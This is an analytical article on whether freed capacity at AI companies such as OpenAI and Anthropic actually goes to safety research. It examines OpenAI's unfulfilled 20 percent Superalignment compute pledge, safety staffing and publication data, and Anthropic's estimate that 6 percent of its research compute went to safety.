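# Does freeing up capacity produce safety research inside AI companies?

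## The promise that safety work will follow when pressure eases

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most powerful AI models. Some of their staff make models more capable, and others study how to make them safe. Both groups work under delivery pressure, the demand to ship products or train new models by a near date. Company leaders and their critics often expect safety research to grow once that pressure eases. They assume that this will free capacity (staff time, money, computing power or management attention) and that the company will then put this capacity into safety.

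In one version of the promise, staff will turn to safety work after the product launches. In another, safety work will grow after the next funding round, when the company can afford more researchers. Other versions are that a pause will give researchers time for safety work, or that AI systems will do the routine work and leave staff free for harder questions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued for pacing, a version of the pause in which companies deliberately slow capability progress so that risk prevention can keep up. He argued that if this gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used the time to advance alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend), they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The argument works only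 if developers do use the time that way. Amodei recalls that in 2023 the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He answers that the models of that year were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that researchers can learn a lot from current ones.

### What a frontier company does with its people and compute

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train, study and run AI models. Frontier companies use it mainly for capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability research, which aims to make models more powerful, needs compute for experiments, generating artificial training data and the final training run that produces a finished model. Safety researchers need it because they learn about models by running, altering and retraining them. Serving customers takes compute because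 every chatbot answer occupies chips, and those customers bring in much of the money for the companies' other work.

A company that postpones a final training run but continues its experiments may free much less compute than the word "pause" implies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3 and 22.6 percent over roughly the following year, with wide margins of error. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

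Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third, by estimate, to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Research and development can include both safety and capability experiments, so this split doesn't show how much went to safety.

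These uses compete because chips are scarce. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, a researcher at the group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI then had around 500,000 chips. One very large training run would have occupied about half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to answer users and run experiments. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on chips in their own clouds, and Epoch AI says in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that the developers may be unable to move those chips to research.

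Companies can also move staff from capabilities work to safety work. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance frontier capabilities to alignment and other projects. An engineer who can train a stronger model can often help study one, so a launch can draw people away from safety work, and its end might free them to return.

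Easing the pressure on an AI company leads to safety research only if the company frees capacity, someone assigns that capacity to safety, and the people who receive it produce research.

### Freeing capacity

A company frees capacity when an urgent task ends or is moved and no other urgent task takes its place. Good evidence of this would be a dated record of staff hours or chips that a launch team gave up, or of a budget that nobody has claimed. A later launch date is weak evidence on its own, because the team may just spend the extra time on the same launch.

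Management researchers call spare capacity organizational slack. Malen (2015), in *Motivating and Enabling Firm Innovation Effort*, uses a standard definition from Nohria and Gulati: whatever a firm has beyond the minimum it needs to produce a given level of output. Unabsorbed slack, most obviously spare cash, isn't committed to any use. Absorbed slack is already part of operations, such as employees or machines that could handle more work. Managers find absorbed slack hard to redeploy quickly because people need retraining and equipment needs refitting. *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* summarises an older scheme by Bourgeois and Singh, which has three classes: available slack, which is liquid; recoverable slack, such as overheads that managers could trim with some effort; and potential slack, which is the firm's capacity to borrow.

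A frontier company can have plenty of cash and still be short of what safety researchers need. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counted $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the listing in November brought in another $81 billion. But the company still has to turn that cash into chips and trained researchers, and it describes the market for compute as intensely competitive.

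It is also doubtful how much of this cash counts as slack. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments to future compute and infrastructure range from $542 billion to $567 billion in Forlini's report to roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's. Slack is defined relative to a given level of output, which a frontier company keeps raising. If managers plan a larger next model, spare money can become necessary before any of it is spent. This is the weakness in the promise to do safety work "after the next funding round". Anthropic listed infrastructure, operating costs and hiring or retaining staff as possible uses of the proceeds, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The staff could include safety researchers, though nothing in that list requires it.

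### Assigning it to safety

Freed capacity goes to safety research if a manager assigns it there or lets staff choose that work. Team lists and compute allocations from before and after the pressure eased would show whether this happened, preferably reported by someone outside the company who has seen internal records. Announcements are weaker evidence. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to alignment work, but only allocation data could show how much the researchers received.

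Fast growth makes those data hard to interpret. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If a company growing at this rate gives safety research 5 percent of its compute in both years, its safety compute triples, but so does all its other compute, with no change in priorities. That is real progress if safety requires a fixed amount of work. For Amodei's argument, however, safety's share of compute is the better measure, because the aim of pacing is for safety work to keep up with capabilities.

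### Producing research

Safety research produces new, general knowledge about how to make AI systems safe. Security and quality work fixes, tests and protects existing systems. It lowers risk, sometimes more than research would, but it does not have to produce new knowledge.

Interpretability is a clear example of safety research. Researchers try to work out why a model behaves as it does by studying its internal computations, and a method that works on one model may help with the next. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a wish list for slower AI development that puts interpretability first, ahead of independent audits of AI companies and automated alignment research.

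Protecting model weights is a clear example of security work. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic named better protection of its weights as one of two main reasons for delaying the training of its next model in November 2026.

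The company's other reason, to improve the quality of the next model's alignment, is a borderline case. Adjusting the training until that one model behaves better is quality work. It becomes research when engineers find out why the adjustment works and show that it holds for other models. One team may do both in the same week, so we can't tell whether a reassignment produced research by counting the people reassigned. Published methods, experimental results and tools that others can apply to different models would be better evidence.

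Evidence of whether a reassignment will yield research arrives slowly. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organization theorist James March (1991) distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement and use of what already works. Organizations need both, and the two compete for the same scarce resources, but the returns from exploration are less certain and come later. Six weeks after a reassignment, a list of fixes is therefore about what one should expect, and a lack of new findings is little evidence of whether research will follow.

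March's distinction between exploration and exploitation is different from the one between capability and safety. Denain and Wu describe the capability experiments that precede a final training run as exploration, so a company could devote all of its spare capacity to this kind of exploration and none to safety. Running a familiar safety test on a new model is exploitation. The reason for the search may also matter. *Exploration and Exploitation in Product Innovation* distinguishes search prompted by a problem from search made possible by slack, and treats the two as affecting exploration differently. A company that moves staff after a security breach has a particular fault to repair, while one that moves them after a launch usually has more choice about what they work on.

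### Two expectations about relief

On one view, safety research is short of time and resources, so easing the pressure helps. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, assumes that safety progress takes time. Human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to do all of the work, and even if AI systems do most of it, they will need time too. Carlsmith describes a company "burning a lead" when it is far enough ahead of its rivals to slow down alone and spend more time on safety without falling behind. The extra time cannot exceed the lead, which may be short when everyone is racing.

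Research on slack, or spare resources, suggests how easing pressure could lead to more safety work. According to Malen's summary of this research, which economists and organisation theorists have built up since Cyert and March, spare funds pay for projects that managers would refuse under scarcity. Managers with money to spare also monitor projects less strictly, so speculative work has time to prove its value. Safety research with no product attached ought to benefit.

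On the opposing view, a company's priorities limit its safety research, so it puts any freed capacity into whatever it already favoured. Malen also draws on the economist Edith Penrose, who argued that idle resources cost money, so managers come under pressure to use them and prefer the more valuable uses. Penrose expected this to lead to innovation that managers think will be profitable, which in an AI company may well mean a stronger model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company with such a plan would already have a use for any spare chips.

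Anthropic's leaders would dispute the part about costs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty doesn't set an amount for safety research, so it only partly answers the sceptics. But Mowshowitz had also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. About a month later, the company announced that it had delayed its next training run, so priorities at such a company can evidently change.

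Anthropic's delay doesn't show which view is right, because the company freed up capacity and directed it to safety and security in the same set of decisions, which should produce more safety work under either view. The views differ on what happens when capacity becomes free with no instruction on how to use it. Safety research should still grow if time and resources are the bottleneck, but if priorities are, managers will give the spare hours and chips to products and capability research unless they have set up a reserved share, meaning a fixed part of staff, money or compute that other teams cannot claim.

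## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would reserve a share of its compute for safety research, which is what people who doubt that spare capacity will go to safety usually ask for. It set up a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Within a year it had disbanded the team, which by several accounts had received a small fraction of the promised compute.

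### What the team was for

In 2023, developers aligned chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. This only works if people can tell good answers from bad ones, so OpenAI expected it to fail once models did work too complex for people to check. The company planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, establish that it was trustworthy, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align superintelligence. Along the way, researchers would use AI to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

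Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he explained that OpenAI's earlier alignment team had two parts. One worked on the company's most capable models. After ChatGPT became a big product, that work moved to other teams and grew to involve probably more than a hundred people. The other part studied problems OpenAI did not have yet, and it became Superalignment. So a successful product had already drawn many people into making current models behave better, which is mostly quality work, and the pledge was meant to protect the research on future problems.

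The team aimed to solve the core technical problems by mid-2027. Leike wanted to know after two years which techniques would work, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished after three. He told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

Leike told Rob Wiblin, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the pledge was for 20 percent of all the compute OpenAI then had access to or had on order. He said this was far more than a threefold increase on the company's earlier investment in alignment, and that nobody had forced OpenAI to promise it. But he also said that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", since another team might scale up a method that Superalignment had developed. In its announcement, OpenAI also said it expected many teams to contribute.

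### How much 20 percent could mean

OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its 2023 compute, but its total compute kept growing. Within weeks, one of Wiblin's listeners noticed that the promised amount might turn out to be a small part of the total.

Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, that it runs all of them in the first year of the pledge, and that its total then doubles every year. If it gives alignment researchers 20 units and keeps that amount fixed for four years, their share of the total falls from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth.

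That is a generous reading. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that the promise came with no clear way to calculate the amount. OpenAI never told the team whether it meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. At 5 percent a year, researchers get 5 units annually, a quarter of the amount under the first reading. The table shows each version as a share of the company's total.

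| Year of the pledge | Company's total (units) | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If OpenAI had promised a fifth of its total compute each year, researchers would have received 300 units over the four years, 15 times the 20 units they get at 5 units a year. Many people understood the pledge this way, including Wiblin, who said in introducing the interview that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources.

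The doubling is an assumption. If compute grew faster, the fixed amount would shrink more quickly as a share of the total. OpenAI's planned spending on compute roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026.

There was a reasonable case for holding most of the compute back. Leike told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, and he expected to need the most compute once there was an automated researcher to run. A budget that provided most of the compute in the fourth year would fit that plan, but the researchers would have had to trust for three years that they would get it.

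### Refused requests and resignations

The half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the 2023 compute. Superalignment's chips came from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between reassessments, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

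According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents, the team got around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. It isn't clear whether this is a percentage of the 2023 stock or of everything OpenAI was running at the time. If it is a percentage of the 2023 stock, the team got less than half of what even the "5% a year" reading would have given it. If it is a percentage of everything OpenAI was running, that reading would still have given the team at least 2.5 percent, unless OpenAI's compute more than doubled within the year. Old chips also do less work per hour, so the team's share of useful computing was probably smaller still.

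Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five of them said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. The sources said that he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said that the team had these problems from the start, which would mean that OpenAI never set aside the compute it had pledged, rather than that the fight over Altman caused much of the shortage. Under either account, the compute wasn't really reserved for the team if getting it depended on one executive's standing.

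Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). His best-known complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

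More departures followed. By August, nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left over several months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). In September, William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a Senate subcommittee that Superalignment's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) also describes long periods when hundreds of engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. If that is right, security work was also losing out to delivery pressure.

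Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But they had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Leike and Saunders described the same shortage under their own names. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions, and when it later defended the pledge, it argued about what the pledge covered but did not dispute the reported amounts.

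### What the team produced anyway

In December 2023 the team published a paper on weak-to-strong generalization. Its experiments used a less powerful AI model to supervise a more powerful one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. Kahn describes the experiments as successful. OpenAI also offered grants to outside researchers working on the same problem. The grants required money but few of OpenAI's chips.

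This counts as safety research, and the team did it while executives were refusing its requests for compute. The team had also done safety research earlier. Before Leike's interview with Filan, his group had already used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons do in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Researchers with an established programme can evidently produce new knowledge without much spare capacity.

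It is harder to say what the missing compute would have added. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had stymied the team's more ambitious ideas. A shortage also affects which research gets done, since a team will tend to choose experiments that it has enough compute to run. Leike had told Wiblin that he was most excited about strategies that use a lot of compute, such as running an automated interpretability method over the entire biggest model, and these were the projects most at risk if OpenAI refused a request for compute.

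### How OpenAI restated the pledge

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike within days. They thanked him and, Kahn reported, wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work as its models raised the stakes. They emphasized testing the models then in development much more than theories about making future ones safe. Such testing is mostly quality work, whereas Superalignment was created to work on models that did not exist yet.

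In July 2024 five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was giving (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years (NDTV). Altman posted on August 1 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*). Neither said publicly how much compute safety researchers were getting.

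OpenAI had a fair point about the team, since it had written in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike had said much the same while he was running Superalignment. But Altman's version changed the purpose of the compute. In 2023 OpenAI had dedicated it to aligning superintelligence, and had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making current models safer. "Safety efforts" could cover all of that existing work. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader would naturally take the 20 percent to be a share of all the compute OpenAI had.

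The broader wording makes the pledge much easier to keep. In August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, it announced that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring is security work and a running cost. OpenAI could count it towards the pledge under the 2024 wording without giving alignment researchers any chips, though that would be very hard to defend under the 2023 wording.

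The four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that OpenAI has broken the literal promise. By then the company may need very little of its computing to keep it. In the example above, researchers would receive 20 units on the "5% a year" reading, which the whole company would use in about nine days of the fourth year.

### The safety groups that came and went

OpenAI set up several other groups whose responsibilities included safety, though most had a different job from Superalignment's. One was the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in late May 2024 with Altman among its leaders. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) describes it as having the same charge as the team Altman had just dismantled. But it was a committee led by board members, and it could oversee research without doing any. Altman left it in September (Morris,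 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on how well it and the world could handle AI that equals or surpasses human intellect. The team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left because he believed his research would have more impact outside the company, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. The Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so OpenAI lost little or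 no alignment research by closing it.

The changes in the summer of 2026 affected larger parts of the safety organisation. In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found that OpenAI and the newspaper agreed that senior staff in existing teams now had separate responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk.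 A company spokesperson said that these staff all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

There are decent arguments for spreading safety staff through a company in this way. Leike valued being close to OpenAI's other teams because he could learn from them whether his methods helped with the next model. But someone has to claim the resources a company promises, and when OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, it removed the group most likely to notice that compute was missing and complain.

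### Which step failed

The pledge failed mainly because OpenAI did not reserve the compute for Superalignment. OpenAI had the compute or had ordered it, and the team had a research plan and two senior leaders. But after announcing the pledge, OpenAI left the team's actual share to a quarterly budget, in which executives could weigh Superalignment's requests against those of other teams.

OpenAI's pledge is limited evidence against the promise in the previous section, because the case can't show what the company would have done with idle chips. Delivery pressure at OpenAI did not ease in 2023. ChatGPT had just become a hit, and giving a fifth of the chips to alignment would have meant taking them from teams that wanted them for products or new models. But the pledge also covered chips that were still on order. OpenAI could have set some of those aside before any other team came to depend on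 them, and there is no sign that it did.

OpenAI could have made the pledge clearer by promising a number of chip-hours per quarter on current hardware and listing the kinds of work that counted. Leike could then have shown after three months that the company was behind, and Altman could not have widened the purpose a year later without openly changing the terms. But I doubt the team would have got many more chips unless someone enforced those terms, because the executives who refused its requests already knew it wanted more.

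A separate budget would have addressed the refusals more directly. If Superalignment had controlled its own chips, McGrew and Murati would have had to take compute away from it, which is harder to do quietly than turning down a request. Some of the chips might have stood idle at first, because the team was small and its methods were not ready to scale, but OpenAI could have lent them to other teams provided Superalignment could recall them. Of the three remedies, this one would probably have made the most difference in the team's first months. However, an executive who can create a separate budget can usually abolish it too, and Sutskever's fall would have been an obvious time to try.

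The remaining option is a check by outsiders. Leike told Filan in 2023 that audits of AI systems must be independent of the company, because people easily talk themselves into believing whatever suits their incentives. He was talking about whether models are safe, but the reasoning applies equally to whether a company has kept a promise about resources. Saunders asked Congress for an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency. The senators asked for a percentage in their letter and OpenAI repeated its promise, which shows how little outsiders can do without access to records.

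Outsiders now have more access than they did then. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company as assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. To check a pledge like the one from 2023, they would also need to see the quarterly compute budget and be free to publish their findings.

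## How much staff, money and compute AI companies give to safety

The growth of AI companies allows a broader test than OpenAI's pledge, which concerned only one company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and four times as much in the same quarter of 2026. A company whose resources quadruple in a year can pay for its most urgent work and have far more left over than before. If a shortage of resources had been holding safety research back, safety's share of those resources should have risen as the shortage eased.

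The public figures are too limited to show whether freeing up capacity produced safety research inside AI companies. Outsiders have roughly estimated the number of safety staff and counted job openings and publications. Anthropic has estimated how it divided its research compute in a single week. Only the counts of job openings and publications show any change over time, and neither closely tracks how much safety research the companies do.

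### Staff and new hiring

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested from a rough estimate of AI companies' staffing that everyone focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most. The total depends on who counts as safety staff. By Jan Leike's account, a hundred or more people were making OpenAI's current models behave better in 2023, and including or excluding a group of that size would change the total considerably. So would Anthropic's transfer of a similar number of employees in November 2026, if all of them went to safety.

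Job advertisements give some idea of the trend. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the companies' hiring pages in early March. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's, making them the largest category at both. Many of these jobs were for technical staff who help customers adopt AI. Research accounted for 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Those figures include both safety and capability research, so the share for safety researchers was probably smaller, though some safety jobs may be counted in other categories.

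OpenAI was also hiring for new ventures, with 15 openings for work on a consumer device, seven in robotics and 21 in chip development. When these companies had money for more staff, they evidently wanted many of the new hires to sell products or develop new ones. This is what one would expect if priorities, rather than resources, limit safety research.

But job openings are weak evidence of staffing because, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. A growing sales team also doesn't necessarily take resources from safety research, since salespeople don't run training experiments and the revenue they bring in can pay for research. The hiring data show what kinds of staff the companies were short of in early 2026, but show little about how they divided their researchers between safety and other work.

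### Published research

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to measure safety's share of the research that companies publish. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Google language model classified each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else, and Finke fitted a curve for each company. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

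Anthropic's fall may not reflect any change in its research. Finke suggested that the company might have started publishing more about products such as its coding tool, Claude Code. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had left out. The method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

A more damaging objection from the comments is that frontier companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. Finke had assumed that successful results would come out after six months or so, but the commenter replied that most never do. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 10 of them on safety. It publishes all 10 safety projects and 10 of the other 90, so safety makes up half of its publications. The next year it runs the same mix but publishes only five of the others, so safety's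 share of publications rises to two thirds even though safety is still 10 percent of the work. Secrecy can therefore make a company look more committed to safety, which could explain OpenAI's apparent improvement.

Finke recommends the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, as a much better measure. But for estimating the share of a company's resources that goes to safety, any staffing numbers that companies disclose to the institute would be more useful than the grades, because a company can earn a better grade by improving its policies while its safety team stays the same size.

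### One week of Anthropic's compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that frontier companies report how they allocate their compute, and includes some of Anthropic's own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work received about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20.

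Anthropic considers this estimate conservative, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company left out work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers, models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. It also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so 6 percent of the compute could support more than 6 percent of the researchers.

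Leaving out the classifiers makes sense here, since running them is security work. Work with two purposes is harder to classify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell, and a company that counted all such work as safety could report almost any share it wanted. Anthropic's stricter rule avoids this but will leave out some real safety research. Gan says the company's staff labelled the work on a best-effort basis, so the figure is approximate even under that rule.

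The press reports disagree about what another number in the same post, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI systems carry out themselves. That would make safety's share of compute about twice as large in this research as at Anthropic overall. EconoTimes gives it as the share of all research compute that went to research by AI systems, in which case it doesn't show how much went to safety.

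The July figures cover only one week, but Anthropic's financial statements give some idea of how its use of compute changed as it grew. Gan calculates that research, model development, internal use and free users accounted for at least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, with paying customers accounting for the rest. The company was therefore spending several times as much as before on these uses, which include all of its research. If the week in July was typical, about 94 percent of the research compute went to work that Anthropic did not classify as safety.

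### Plenty of cash and too few chips

In October 2026 Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so money was not the obstacle. Mowshowitz adds that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It reported a loss of about $80 billion, but he attributes the loss to an accounting rule that required Anthropic to revalue some notes when its share price rose.

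Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. If 73 percent of that was for research, and 6 percent of the research was on safety, safety compute cost roughly $390 million, or 0.3 percent of the company's cash on hand. Anthropic could have doubled that spending with another 0.3 percent of its cash.

But it would have had to find the chips. In its Form S-1, filed in October, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among customers, its own staff and the development of new models. In other passages Gan cites, it wrote that demand for compute had historically exceeded its capacity, and that it gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it can use the chips. Money can buy more chips for a later year, but any extra chips for safety this month have to come from another team or a customer.

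The shortage is partly a choice. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" in the filing and gives frontier research priority. Gan infers that it sells less compute than customers would buy because it values using a chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn. Anthropic's managers are therefore willing to withhold compute from a profitable use to pursue a goal they care about. They could do this for safety research too, but by the company's own estimate, most of the research it favours is not about safety.

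More chips may not end the competition for them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic can expand their compute faster than the world total grows because their revenue and funding are growing quickly. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion, because faster researchers have more ideas to test.

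A fall in customer demand could leave chips idle. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to buying compute while its customers can leave at any time. If many of them left, safety researchers could use the spare chips at little extra cost, because the company would already have agreed to pay for them. But its profit margins would also be shrinking, and managers would want to use the chips for whatever might bring the customers back.

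The filing gives little information about how much safety receives. In it, Anthropic says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Accounts of this kind don't separate safety from other research, and Gan took the 6 percent figure from the September post instead.

### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of that. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a budget also pays for staff and "ethical use" is a broad category, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

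The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, with the safety research open to outside inspection. Governments have not adopted such minimums. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors check their controls. Gan notes that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

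Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of who gives up compute when a minimum share is reserved for safety.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

The model covers the period in which AI takes over AI development, from when it can automate coding to when it surpasses the top human experts. This takes 18 months at full speed. The company's total compute doubles every six months. In the reference case, it gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety therefore gets about 9 percent of the compute used for research, slightly more than in Anthropic's estimate.

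The pace of capability research varies with the square root of the compute it receives. A company that halves the share of its compute going to this research therefore slows to 71 percent of its former pace and finishes about four months late. The delay would be seven and a half months if the company's compute were not growing. Growth shortens the delay because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

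Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the risk of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. In the reference case, half of this learning needs no compute of its own, because a company also learns by studying models it has already released. The other half varies with the square root of safety compute.

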